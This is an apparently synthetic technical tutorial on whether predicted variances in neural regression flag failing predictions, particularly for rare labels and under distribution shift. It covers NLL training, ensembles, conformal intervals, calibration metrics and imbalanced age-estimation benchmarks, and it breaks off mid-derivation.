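# Does predicted variance flag the predictions that will fail? Regression uncertainty under rare labels and distribution shift

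## How a network learns to state its own uncertainty, and why common labels dominate

Regression means predicting a number from an input, such as a person's age from a photograph or the distance to each surface in a room. An ordinary regression network returns one number. Some networks return two, a best guess and a measure of how far off it may be. Given a photograph of a face, such a network might return a mean of 34 years and a standard deviation of 5. If we read this as a normal (Gaussian) distribution, there is about a 68% probability that the person is between 29 and 39, and a 90% probability that they are between roughly 26 and 42. A user could then send every face with a standard deviation above 10 to a human. This helps only if the standard deviation is large where the errors are large, and the way a network learns it doesn't guarantee that for faces unlike most of those in the training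 set.

### A loss for a quantity without labels

Data are heteroscedastic when the amount of noise around the true value depends on the input, and heteroscedastic regression estimates that amount along with the mean. The usual method for neural networks dates from the mid-1990s, when Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, added a second output unit to predict the variance. This unit uses an exponential function to keep the variance positive, and it has its own hidden layer, which receives both the raw input and the outputs of the hidden units used to predict the mean.

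The awkward part is the training target. Every photograph comes with an age, but no photograph comes with a correct variance. Nix and Weigend got round this by choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable, which amounts to minimising the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL). For an input x with label y, predicted mean μ(x) and predicted variance σ²(x), the NLL is, up to a constant,

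½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)).

A large variance makes the second term small, whatever the error, but it increases the first term. Let E be the expected squared error at some input, averaged over the training labels for that input. If the mean is held fixed, the expected loss as a function of the variance v is ½ log v + E/(2v). Its slope is (v − E)/(2v²), which is negative when v is below E and positive when v is above it, so the only minimum is at v = E. The best predicted variance is therefore the expected squared error at that input.

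Suppose the typical error for a certain kind of face is 5 years, so that E is 25. A standard deviation of 5 then gives an expected loss of 2.11. Doubling it to 10 raises the loss to 2.43, and halving it to 2.5 raises the loss to 2.92, so the loss penalizes overconfidence more than excess caution. But E is an average over the training distribution, which is the source of most of the trouble with rare labels.

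The minimiser also mixes two things. The expected squared error is the noise in the labels plus the squared gap between the predicted mean and the true one. Nix and Weigend put this to use on a recording of a laser's intensity, where they knew that the measurement noise was a roughly uniform rounding error, so that any variation in the predicted variance had to come from a poor fit. The predicted standard deviation had a correlation of 0.56 with the size of the error on the training points and 0.37 on 23,950 further points. On those further points 88.0% of errors fell within two standard deviations, where a Gaussian would have 95.4%. (A correlation well below 1 is no scandal in itself. In a synthetic test where they knew the true noise level, even that true level had a correlation of only 0.58 with individual errors, because a standard deviation describes a spread and single draws from it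 vary.)

### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

Most of the later literature distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observations. For example, two people with near-identical photographs may be 31 and 38, and more photographs will not tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and enough data removes it. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, hold that a variance output trained by the loss above captures aleatoric uncertainty but not epistemic uncertainty. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) takes the same position.

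The laser network's variance did pick up a failing of the model. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) offers an account that fits both cases, in which the variance output absorbs the whole residual error and treats all of it as aleatoric. The output can therefore learn any error that recurs in its training examples, whatever the cause, but not errors that occur only on inputs missing from those examples.

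Kendall and Gal showed the gap in an experiment where they trained networks to estimate distance from single images, using a quarter, a half or all of the Make3D dataset. They measured epistemic uncertainty separately by switching off random parts of the network at test time and recording how much the predictions changed. They then ran two of the networks on NYUv2, an unrelated set of indoor scenes.

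| Training data | Test data | Root-mean-square error | Mean aleatoric variance | Mean epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | not given | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | not given | 0.461 | 4.87 |

Training on a quarter of the data instead of all of it more than doubled the squared error but hardly changed the learned variance. On unfamiliar scenes, the variance fell slightly. These are averages over all pixels from one dataset pair, so they are weak evidence about individual predictions. Kendall and Gal also found that on ordinary test images, the two kinds of uncertainty, each modelled alone, ranked pixels about equally well. So the variance output, which takes little compute, may be good enough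 on familiar data.

### Three other ways to get an interval

An ensemble is the most direct attempt to add the missing part. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several mean-and-variance networks (five by default) on the same data from different random starting weights, and average the resulting distributions. If network m predicts mean μₘ and variance σₘ², and μ* is the average of the means, the combined variance is

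σ*² = average of σₘ² + average of (μₘ − μ*)².

The first part is the mean of the learned variances, and the second is the disagreement, measured as the variance of the networks' guesses. If five networks guess ages of 30, 32, 34, 36 and 38 for one face, each with a standard deviation of 5, the combined variance is 25 + 8 = 33 and the standard deviation rises to 5.7. But disagreement only reflects error that differs between training runs. If all five networks guess near 60 for an eighty-year-old, the second part stays small despite the large error.

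Quantile regression drops the Gaussian assumption. For a 90% interval, a network is trained to output two values, one with 5% of labels below it and one with 95% below it. The training uses the pinball loss, which weights errors in the two directions unequally. For the 95% quantile, a label one year above the output adds 0.95 to the loss and a label one year below adds 0.05, so the loss is smallest when about 5% of labels lie above the output. The interval's width can vary with the input, and the interval need not be symmetric. However, its coverage is not guaranteed on finite data, and Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, found that intervals from neural networks trained this way can contain far fewer true values than they should.

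Split conformal prediction does carry a guarantee. The version that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, present first works as follows:

1. Fit any model on one part of the data.
2. Compute the absolute errors on the held-out part, which has n examples, and sort them.
3. For 90% intervals, take the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 held-out faces this is the 90th smallest.
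4. Put that amount on either side of every new prediction.

The interval then contains the true value with a probability of at least 90%, however bad the model is, as long as the held-out examples and the new one are exchangeable. This means that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but it generally fails when the new photographs come from a different camera than the held-out ones.

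The basic recipe has two limits that matter for rare labels. First, it gives every face an interval of the same width. Romano and colleagues instead start from quantile regression and use the held-out errors to widen or narrow its intervals. On their simulated data, this cut the average width from 2.91 to 1.99, with coverage near 91% both times. Second, the guarantee is an average over all inputs, and their method doesn't change that. If 5% of faces belong to rare ages and only 40% of their intervals contain the true age, coverage of 92.6% on the remaining faces still brings the total to 90%. No procedure can guarantee the right coverage at every input without assumptions about the data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts earlier work that proved this impossible for arbitrary continuous distributions.

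### Two collections of faces

Label imbalance means that some target values are common in the training set and others are rare. The standard testbeds come from *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* (Yang, Zha and colleagues, 2021), which sorted existing face collections into one-year age bins, left the skew in the training sets unchanged, and built validation and test sets balanced over age. Researchers still use these testbeds. *Injecting Distributional Awareness into MLLMs via Reinforcement Learning for Deep Imbalanced Regression* (2026) uses the same 12,208 training faces and 2,140 test faces from the smaller testbed.

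Yang and colleagues split the ages into three regions by how many training images each age has. Many-shot ages have over 100, medium-shot ages 20 to 100, and few-shot ages under 20. A test image belongs to the region of its true age. The table gives the region sizes from the appendix to *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression*, along with the errors of a plain network with no variance output and no correction for imbalance.

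| | AgeDB-DIR | IMDB-WIKI-DIR |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 12,208 | 191,509 |
| Test images | 2,140 | 11,022 |
| Range of age labels | 0 to 101 | 0 to 186 |
| Training images per one-year bin | 1 to 353 | 1 to 7,149 |
| Mean absolute error, all ages (years) | 7.77 | 8.06 |
| many-shot ages | 6.62 | 7.23 |
| medium-shot ages | 9.55 | 15.12 |
| few-shot ages | 13.67 | 26.33 |

In both collections, the training ages cluster in the middle of the range, with few small children and few very old people. IMDB-WIKI-DIR also includes an age label of 186, which cannot be right, and *Balanced Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Imbalanced Regression* (2025) identifies label noise and imbalance as the dataset's two difficulties. Yang and colleagues describe AgeDB's hand-collected labels as free of noise. High predicted variance at the top of the IMDB-WIKI-DIR range could therefore be a correct response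 to wrong labels, so AgeDB-DIR is a better test of the effect of rarity alone.

The overall errors also weight ages less evenly than the descriptions of the test sets suggest. On IMDB-WIKI-DIR, the error is 8.06 overall, 7.23 for many-shot ages and 26.33 for few-shot ages, which is possible only if few-shot faces make up at most about 4% of the test images. The same arithmetic gives at most about 16% for AgeDB-DIR. A method could therefore get the rare ages entirely wrong without raising the overall error much.

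### Why the common ages win

Even a perfectly trained network would make these larger errors. Ren, Zhang and colleagues show why in *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression*, using Bayes' rule. The probability of an age given a face is proportional to the likelihood of that face at that age multiplied by the age's frequency in the training set. A network that fits its training data well therefore learns both factors, and it still favors the ages that were common in training when it is tested on a set where they are no more common than others.

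The same argument applies to the variance. Suppose a blurred face fits a sixty-year-old and an eighty-year-old equally well, and the training set has nine people of sixty for every one of eighty. The mean that minimises squared error is 62. The expected squared error around it is 0.9 × 2² + 0.1 × 18² = 36, so the ideal network predicts a standard deviation of 6. If the person is eighty, the error is 18 years, or three standard deviations. On a balanced test set, where the two ages are equally likely, the expected squared error for this face is 164, more than four times the predicted variance. The prediction is still optimal for the training loss, because the network must predict one variance for the face and the face doesn't show whether the true age is the rare one.

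A label's rarity depends on how many training examples neighbouring labels have, as well as on its own count. Yang and colleagues gave an image classification task and an age prediction task the same skewed label histogram. The correlation between test error and the number of training examples was −0.76 for the classes but only −0.47 for the ages. It strengthened to −0.83 when they smoothed the age histogram so that each age also counted its neighbours. A network predicts an age with three training images better when the neighbouring ages have many images than when they have none.

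Yang and colleagues compared a trained network's average internal features across ages. The features for ages 0 to 6, where images were scarce, closely resembled those for age 30, where images were plentiful. A variance output computed from such features may well give a toddler's image the same variance as a thirty-year-old's.

### Rare, absent and changed

Papers on uncertainty often use "shift" for several situations that test a predicted variance in different ways. In label shift, only the frequencies of the labels change, as when a network trains on a skewed distribution of ages and is tested on a balanced one. Eighty-year-olds look the same in both sets, and the network has trained on at least a handful of examples of every age. Ren and colleagues include this shift in their definition of imbalanced regression. Label shift also matters for conformal intervals because a held-out slice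 of the skewed training set is not exchangeable with a balanced test set, though a balanced validation set can be.

Some labels may be missing from training altogether. Yang and colleagues removed whole ranges of ages from a subset of IMDB-WIKI-DIR and tested on all ages. The plain network's mean absolute error was 9.32 years for ages with training data, 16.13 for missing ages between them and 18.19 for ages beyond the training range. The training loss included no residuals from the missing ages, so any increase in predicted variance there has to carry over from neighbouring ages.

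The inputs can also change, as when Kendall and Gal applied their depth networks to NYUv2. The labels may still be common ones. Statisticians call this covariate shift if some kinds of input become more or less frequent but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. A new camera or a new hospital can change that relation too. Good behaviour on rare ages is no evidence of good behaviour with a new camera, because a training set can contain thousands of thirty-year-olds but none photographed in poor light.

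The facts so far give reasons to expect either high or low predicted variance for rare labels. Errors are larger there, and the NLL is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so the variance should rise. On AgeDB-DIR the few-shot error is about twice the many-shot error, which implies roughly four times the variance if the errors have a similar spread around their average. But a few-shot age supplies fewer than 20 of the more than 12,000 residuals, and a large network can fit those few images almost exactly. Jordahn and colleagues report that the predicted variances of such networks shrink to near zero unless held-out data correct them. Nix and Weigend guarded against this by first fitting the variance on the half of the data that had not trained the mean. On this account, the variance stays low for rare ages because the training set contains too few of the errors the network would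 need to learn from.

Both can also be partly right. If the predicted variance doubles for faces with rare labels when it should quadruple, many of those faces would still rank near the top of a list for human review, but their intervals would be too narrow.

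## How to measure whether uncertainty tracks error, overall and for rare labels

The ranking of the predicted variances and their scale are separate properties, and most measures respond to only one. Suppose a test set has N cases, and case i has a true value yᵢ, a predicted mean μᵢ and a predicted standard deviation σᵢ.

### Measures of scale

Interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their stated intervals:

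coverage = (number of cases with lower limit ≤ yᵢ ≤ upper limit) / N.

For a Gaussian 90% interval, the limits are μᵢ ± 1.645σᵢ. Coverage well below 90% means the model is overconfident, and coverage well above it means the intervals are wider than they need to be. But anyone can reach a target coverage by changing the interval widths, as *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2025) points out. For example, a model that estimates age has 90% coverage if it gives nine faces in ten an interval from 0 to 120 years and the tenth an interval of zero width.

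Coverage should therefore be reported with the average interval width, or the two should be combined in a single score. The interval score is the width plus a penalty for each miss, and lower is better. For 90% intervals, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the true value and the nearest limit. An age interval from 26 to 42 scores 16 if the person is 40 and 76 if the person is 45.

Coverage at 90% also says little about the 50% or 99% intervals. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, check several levels p₁, p₂, … at once. For each level they count the share p̂ⱼ of true values at or below the predicted pⱼ quantile, and compute

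calibration error = Σⱼ wⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²,

with every weight wⱼ set to 1 in their experiments. If only 80 of 100 true ages lie below their predicted 95% quantiles, that level adds 0.15², or 0.0225. Here this measure is the quantile calibration error. (The names vary between papers. Wibbeke and colleagues list it as the "calibration score" and use "quantile calibration error" for a different quantity.)

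A model can have zero quantile calibration error and still be useless. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that ignores the photograph and always outputs the overall distribution of ages, so they also report sharpness, the average predicted variance. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, found a more damaging example. Their true values are standard normal, and each forecast is a Cauchy distribution (a bell shape with very heavy tails) centred on zero, whose width is the absolute value of a second, independent standard normal draw. The ratio of two independent standard normal draws follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so a share p of true values falls below the predicted p quantile at every level, and the forecasts have zero calibration error even though their widths are random.

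Levi and colleagues therefore compare variance and error among cases with similar predicted variance. They sort the test cases by σᵢ and cut them into B bins of equal size. In each bin they compute the root of the mean predicted variance (RMV) and the root of the mean squared error (RMSE). The expected normalised calibration error is

ENCE = (1/B) Σⱼ |RMV(j) − RMSE(j)| / RMV(j).

If the RMV is 4 years in one bin and 8 in another, and the RMSE is 4 and 12, the ENCE is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. Random standard deviations give a high ENCE because the RMV differs between bins and the RMSE doesn't. But a network that gives every face the same standard deviation scores close to zero if that value is correct on average. Levi and colleagues therefore pair the ENCE with the coefficient of variation of the σᵢ (their standard deviation divided by their mean), which is zero for such a network.

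The ENCE also has no natural threshold for acceptable calibration. Even with perfectly calibrated variances and normal errors, chance differences between RMV and RMSE give an ENCE of about 0.06 with 100 cases per bin and 0.13 with 20. Wibbeke and colleagues rank it as one of the two most dependable measures they tested, while Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, reports that it cannot be used directly to validate a model. The lack of a threshold helps to reconcile these findings, because the ENCE can rank two models on the same data and bins without showing whether either is good enough.

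### Measures of order

The simplest measure of ranking quality is Spearman's correlation. Rank the cases by absolute error and again by σᵢ, and let dᵢ be the difference between the two ranks of case i. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (N(N² − 1)).

A value of 1 means identical orders and 0 means no monotonic relation.

Sparsification measures how quickly the average error falls as the most uncertain cases are dropped. Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow*, used it on networks that estimate the motion of each pixel between two video frames. They removed the pixels with the highest variance step by step and recorded the average error of the rest. They then drew an "oracle" curve by removing the pixels with the largest true errors first. The sparsification error is the gap between the curves, and its area is

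AUSE = ∫₀¹ [e_σ(r) − e_oracle(r)] dr,

where e(r) is the average error left after removing a share r of the cases. Lower is better. For one of their networks, removing the 20% most uncertain pixels of an animated film halved the average error. A single network with a variance output had an AUSE of 0.133 on this film. Ensembles of eight networks without variance outputs, which had only their disagreement to go on, had between 0.191 and 0.212. This is good evidence that a learned variance can order errors well, though pixels from one film are a narrow test.

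AUSE should not be expected to reach zero even when the predicted standard deviations are correct, because individual errors still vary. If the noise is the same everywhere, the correct variance is constant and cannot rank the predictions. A low Spearman correlation may therefore reflect the data more than the network, and values from different datasets are not comparable. *U²Flow* (2026) reports both AUSE and Spearman's correlation for optical flow, but both metrics use only the order of the predicted uncertainties.

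Selective prediction uses the same order to make decisions. A selective model gives a prediction when σ²(x) is at or below a threshold τ and otherwise abstains. Two quantities describe it:

prediction rate = P(σ²(x) ≤ τ)

selective error = E[(y − μ(x))² | σ²(x) ≤ τ].

Varying τ traces a curve of error against prediction rate, which is the sparsification curve with its horizontal axis reversed. *SelectiveNet* (2019) and other papers on the subject call the prediction rate "coverage", which is a different quantity from interval coverage.

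Using the variance here has a good theoretical basis. *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) recounts a proof that, under squared error, the best selective model for any required prediction rate predicts whenever the true conditional variance is below a threshold. The proof assumes that the predicted mean is the true conditional mean. If the predicted mean is biased for some faces, the threshold should apply to the expected squared error, which includes the bias. The selective error is an average over accepted cases, so it can fall while the error for one group of those cases rises.

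The last ranking measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), requires a definition of a bad prediction, such as an age error above 10 years. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad prediction has a higher variance than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counted as half. Random scores give 0.5. The result depends on the error cut-off, and it can make variance seem more useful than it is when bad predictions are rare. Suppose 20 predictions in 1,000 are bad. With an AUROC of about 0.93, a variance threshold might flag 16 of the 20 bad predictions and 98 of the 980 good ones, so only about one flag in seven would be right.

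### Scores for the mean and variance together

The Gaussian NLL works as a test score as well as a training loss. The main alternative is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(z) is the predicted probability that the true value is at most z, then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. For a Gaussian forecast with z = (y − μ)/σ this becomes

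σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The CRPS has the unit of the target, and for a forecast that consists of a single number it equals the absolute error. Both scores are proper, which means that on average no forecast scores better than the true distribution.

Rescaling the variances separates the measures that depend only on their order from those that also depend on their size. If a network's errors are normal and its variances are exactly right, dividing every variance by ten makes them all too small but leaves their order unchanged. Spearman's correlation, AUSE, AUROC and the curve of error against prediction rate therefore keep their values, and a perfect ranking would stay perfect. *CUAHN-VIO* (2022), which estimates camera motion, shows the same effect with two sets of uncertainties that give identical sparsification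 plots, although one set is too small and the other too large.

| Measure | Correct variance | Ten times too small | Ten times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ranking measures | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90% | 40% | almost 100% |
| ENCE (very large bins) | 0 | 2.16 | 0.68 |
| Rise in expected NLL | 0 | 3.35 | 0.70 |
| Expected CRPS, in units of the true σ | 0.564 | 0.658 | 0.862 |

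The two proper scores rank the two mistakes in opposite order. The NLL rises almost five times as much for the variance that is too small as for the one that is too large, whereas the CRPS rises by 17% for the small variance and 53% for the large one. The small variance is the more serious problem for someone who wants a warning before a prediction fails, and a good CRPS is weak evidence that the variance is not too small.

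Both scores also depend on the accuracy of the predicted mean, not just the variance. For example, a network with an RMSE of 5 years and a correct standard deviation of 5 has an expected NLL of 2.11. A second network has an RMSE of 4 years but predicts a variance of 10 when the correct value is 16. Its expected NLL is better, at 1.95, even though its 90% intervals contain only 81% of true ages if its errors are normal.

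Wibbeke and colleagues compared calibration measures on real, synthetic and deliberately miscalibrated data, and found that the measures often led to opposite conclusions about the same recalibrated model. They warn that this lets researchers pick whichever measure gives the best result. A claim that a method "improves uncertainty" is therefore hard to assess without separate measures of order and scale.

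### What an average can hide

A model's overall coverage can hide failures on rare ages, even with conformal intervals. Suppose 90% intervals contain the true age for 874 of 950 people of common ages (92%) and 26 of 50 people of rare ages (52%), which is 90% overall. The model is marginally calibrated, meaning its coverage is correct on average over the whole test set, but it is not conditionally calibrated, which would require correct coverage within each kind of case.

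Binning by predicted variance need not reveal the problem. If the network gives rare faces the same range of variances as common ones, each of ten bins holds about 95 common cases and 5 rare ones, and coverage is close to 90% in all ten. Pernot has names for the two checks. With Z as the error divided by the predicted standard deviation, they are:

- consistency, where the average of Z² is 1 among cases with the same predicted uncertainty;
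- adaptivity, where the average of Z² is 1 among cases with the same input features.

Neither implies the other, unless the uncertainty rises or falls steadily with the feature. Pernot's example is a network that predicts molecular energies, with uncertainties its developers had already recalibrated. The average of Z² over 13,885 test molecules was 0.96, close to the ideal value of 1. A plot of Z² against molecular mass, however, showed that the uncertainties were probably too large for molecules lighter than the main cluster and slightly too small for heavier ones. Calibration was good where the data were dense and worse at the margins. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) adds that most validation studies stop at average calibration and consistency.

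Newer methods look for badly covered inputs without bins chosen in advance. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, train a classifier to predict from the input whether the interval will contain the true value. If the classifier does better on average than a constant guess of 90%, coverage must depend on the input, and the size of the improvement gives a cautious estimate of how much.

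*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) also trains a model to estimate coverage at each input. It then averages the absolute difference between estimated and target coverage, and reports shortfall and excess separately. With perfect estimates, this method would show coverage averaging 38 percentage points below the target for 5% of the 1,000 people in the example, and 2 points above it for the other 95%. But the model that estimates coverage also needs examples, and it has the fewest for rare cases.

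Ranking measures computed over the whole test set can also hide poor ranking within groups. A network might give every eighty-year-old a high variance and every thirty-year-old a low one, with no useful order inside either group. If errors are larger for the eighty-year-olds, Spearman's correlation between variance and error is positive over the whole test set, even though the variance doesn't help decide which predictions for eighty-year-olds to trust.

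### Why scoring by true label can mislead

Papers on imbalanced regression report the error of the predicted mean separately for common and rare labels. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026), for instance, lists three error measures for many-, medium- and few-shot labels. Grouping coverage by true label in the same way can make a perfect forecast look badly overconfident.

Let the true value y be standard normal, so that values near 0 are common and values near 3 are rare. The model receives a measurement x, which is y plus independent standard normal noise. By Bayes' rule, the density of y given x is proportional to exp(−(x − y)²/2) × exp(−y²/2), so y given x is normal with mean x/2 and variance 1/2. No forecast based on x can be better than this distribution, whose 90% interval is x/2 ± 1.163.

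Among cases with y = 3, the measurements are spread around 3 with variance 1, so the predicted means are spread around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The interval reaches 3 only if the predicted mean is at least 1.837, which is 0.674 standard deviations above its average. This happens 25% of the time, so the 90% intervals miss three quarters of these cases even though the forecast is ideal. A measurement of 3 usually comes from a smaller true value plus positive noise, so the forecast correctly predicts a value below the measurement.

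If all values of y are instead equally likely, Bayes' rule gives N(x, 1). The interval x ± 1.645 then contains the true value 90% of the time at every y, including y = 3. The table compares the two forecasts in the original population, where y is standard normal.

| Value | N(x/2, 1/2), cases with this true y | N(x/2, 1/2), cases with this x | N(x, 1), cases with this true y | N(x, 1), cases with this x |
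|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| 1 | 91% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 63% | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 25% | 90% | 90% | 58% |

Each forecast is right at every value under one grouping but not under the other. A user knows the measurement x but not the true label y. When the measurement is 3, the forecast that passes when cases are grouped by true label has only a 58% chance of being right. Its intervals are also 41% wider than the other forecast's, and its squared error is twice as large.

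Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If people judge forecasts only after extreme events, always predicting an extreme becomes a good strategy. Their simulation, which has the same structure with somewhat more noise, compared the ideal forecast with an "extremist" one that adds 2.5 to every prediction. Over all cases, the mean absolute error was 0.64 for the ideal forecast and 2.51 for the extremist. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

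The distortion depends on how noisy the inputs are. When the standard deviation of the noise falls from 1 to 1/3, the ideal forecast's coverage at y = 3 rises from 25% to 77%. Lerch and colleagues likewise found that the extremist forecast scored worse even on extreme outcomes when the signal was strong. The effect may be small for photographs clear enough to pin down an age, and larger for blurred ones. So if a few-shot bin has 60% coverage, the variance may be too small, or the network may have learned how common each age is.

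Results by true label are still useful. If intervals miss the true age for half of all eighty-year-olds, someone running an age check needs to know that. But this figure alone doesn't show that the variance output has failed to learn its task.

### Balanced test sets and a change of assumption

The result also depends partly on the choice of test set. On labels drawn from the original population, the intervals of N(x/2, 1/2) contain 90% of true values. If y is instead spread evenly between −3 and 3, the same intervals contain 73%. The balanced test sets of AgeDB-DIR and IMDB-WIKI-DIR create this kind of change in the label distribution.

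A balanced metric groups the test set by label and weights the groups equally. Ren and colleagues note that, for any test set, this is equivalent to using an ordinary metric on a hypothetical balanced one. Macro-averaged results over ages therefore describe a population in which every age is equally common.

The same authors' training loss, Balanced MSE, builds that population into the model. Let p_bal(y|x) be the probability of a label when all labels are equally common, and p_train(y) the frequency of the label in training. The two are related by

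p_train(y|x) = p_bal(y|x) p_train(y) / ∫ p_bal(y′|x) p_train(y′) dy′.

The network outputs the mean of a Gaussian p_bal. During training, the loss uses the formula to convert this Gaussian into p_train, then scores p_train on the skewed data. Test-time predictions use p_bal directly. In the toy example, the network would output N(x, 1), and the formula would turn it into N(x/2, 1/2), which would fit the training data perfectly.

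Balanced MSE can thus improve results on rare ages without any new information about them, by changing the assumed label distribution. That change is right if the model will be used on a balanced population, but the ordinary forecast is better if deployment looks like the training set. The Gaussian in the version above also has a single noise variance for all inputs, so the loss alone doesn't provide a variance that flags individual faces.

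### Other ways to examine the tail

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. A good forecast should be right on average among all cases that receive it, so low coverage in such a group is a real fault. When predicting age from photographs, this means binning by predicted age, predicted variance, or a property of the photograph such as sharpness, all of which are available before the true age is known.

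A bin of high predictions can leave out many of the people with rare labels. An eighty-year-old whose predicted age is 62, for example, falls in the bin for 62, among many people who really are about that age. The test set must also have the label frequencies of the population that the forecast is for. In the toy example with all labels equally common, N(x/2, 1/2) covers only 36% of the cases with x = 3. If the test set is balanced and deployment won't be, testers can weight its cases by the expected label frequencies, though rare ages will then get very little weight.

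A second approach keeps all the cases and changes the score. It might seem enough to multiply the CRPS by a weight that is large for rare outcomes, but this recreates the dilemma. If the true density is g(y) and the weight is w(y), Lerch and colleagues explain, the best forecast for the weighted score is proportional to w(y)g(y). Forecasters then gain by overstating whatever the weight favours. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011, puts the weight inside the integral:

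twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

With w(z) equal to 1 above a threshold r and 0 below it, the score compares predicted and actual outcomes only in the range above r. Cases with outcomes below r still count, so a false alarm worsens the score. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) gives a form that is easy to compute. For this weight, it replaces every value below r with r, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then takes the ordinary CRPS.

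Lerch and colleagues applied both approaches to their simulation, with a threshold of 1.64. The "unconditional" forecast gives the overall distribution for every input.

| Forecast | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, only outcomes above 1.64 | twCRPS, threshold 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The weighted score ranks the ideal forecast first again, but only slightly ahead of one that ignores the input. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests based on weighted scores were generally no better at distinguishing a right forecast from a wrong one than tests based on ordinary scores. Like the ordinary CRPS, the weighted score also mixes errors in the mean with errors in the variance.

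Weather researchers already use this score on AI models. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses it to compare an AI model with a conventional one on heavy rain. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) prefers it to a related score that weights quantiles of the forecast, because the quantile-weighted score emphasises parts of the forecast distribution rather than particular outcomes. A study that predicts age could similarly set the threshold at 75 years.

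### How little twenty cases can show

Rare labels also leave few test cases. If the true coverage is c, the standard error of the coverage measured on n cases is √(c(1 − c)/n). For c = 90% and n = 20, this is 6.7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would have measured coverage of 80% or less in about 13% of bins of 20 cases. A model with a true coverage of 75% would have measured coverage of 90% or more in about 9% of them. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point at 90% coverage requires 900 cases.

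AgeDB-DIR has only about 21 test images per year of age, so a coverage figure for a single age means very little. Pooling all few-shot ages helps, but it yields at most about 340 images, so the standard error is at least 1.6 percentage points if true coverage is 90%. Even with only 50 rare cases, as in the earlier example, the gap between 52% and 90% coverage is nine standard errors, too large to be explained by chance.

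Measures built on squared errors need still more data. With normal errors and correct variances, the average of Z² over 20 cases has a standard error of 0.32 around its target of 1. Pernot recommends at least 100 cases per bin for confidence intervals on this average, and up to 1,000 if the errors have heavy tails. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) warns about the same problem, which arises because a few extreme cases can dominate an average of squares.

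These figures reflect only the random variation from which test cases were drawn. Retraining the same network from different starting weights also changes the results. *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* (2026) finds that results for rare labels can be unstable between such runs, and that current practice largely overlooks this. So if each method was trained only once, a difference of a few points between them on few-shot ages is hardly evidence that one is better.

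### Four questions for any predicted variance

1. Does the variance order the errors correctly? Spearman's correlation, AUSE, AUROC and the curve of error against prediction rate bear on this, whatever the scale.
2. Is its scale right? Interval coverage with the average width, the quantile calibration error and the ENCE bear on this. A good NLL or CRPS may come from an accurate mean.
3. Do both hold for rare labels? An answer needs separate results for the rare-label region, the number of cases behind them, and the label frequencies of the test set.
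4. Do both survive a shift? An answer needs the same measures on data from the new source, without first using the labels of those test cases to correct the variance.

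## Training by likelihood on long-tailed data

Training with the NLL can raise or lower the predicted variance for rare labels, depending on how large the training errors on them are. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the variance rises and that this makes the predicted mean less accurate. The paper proposes DUO (Decoupled Uncertainty Optimization), a training method for long-tailed data, meaning data with imbalanced labels.

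### The gradient argument

Training adjusts each output in small steps, guided by the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that output. Write r for the residual y − μ(x), so that the loss L for one example is ½ log σ² + r²/(2σ²). The mean appears only in the second term, and the derivative of r² with respect to μ is −2r, so

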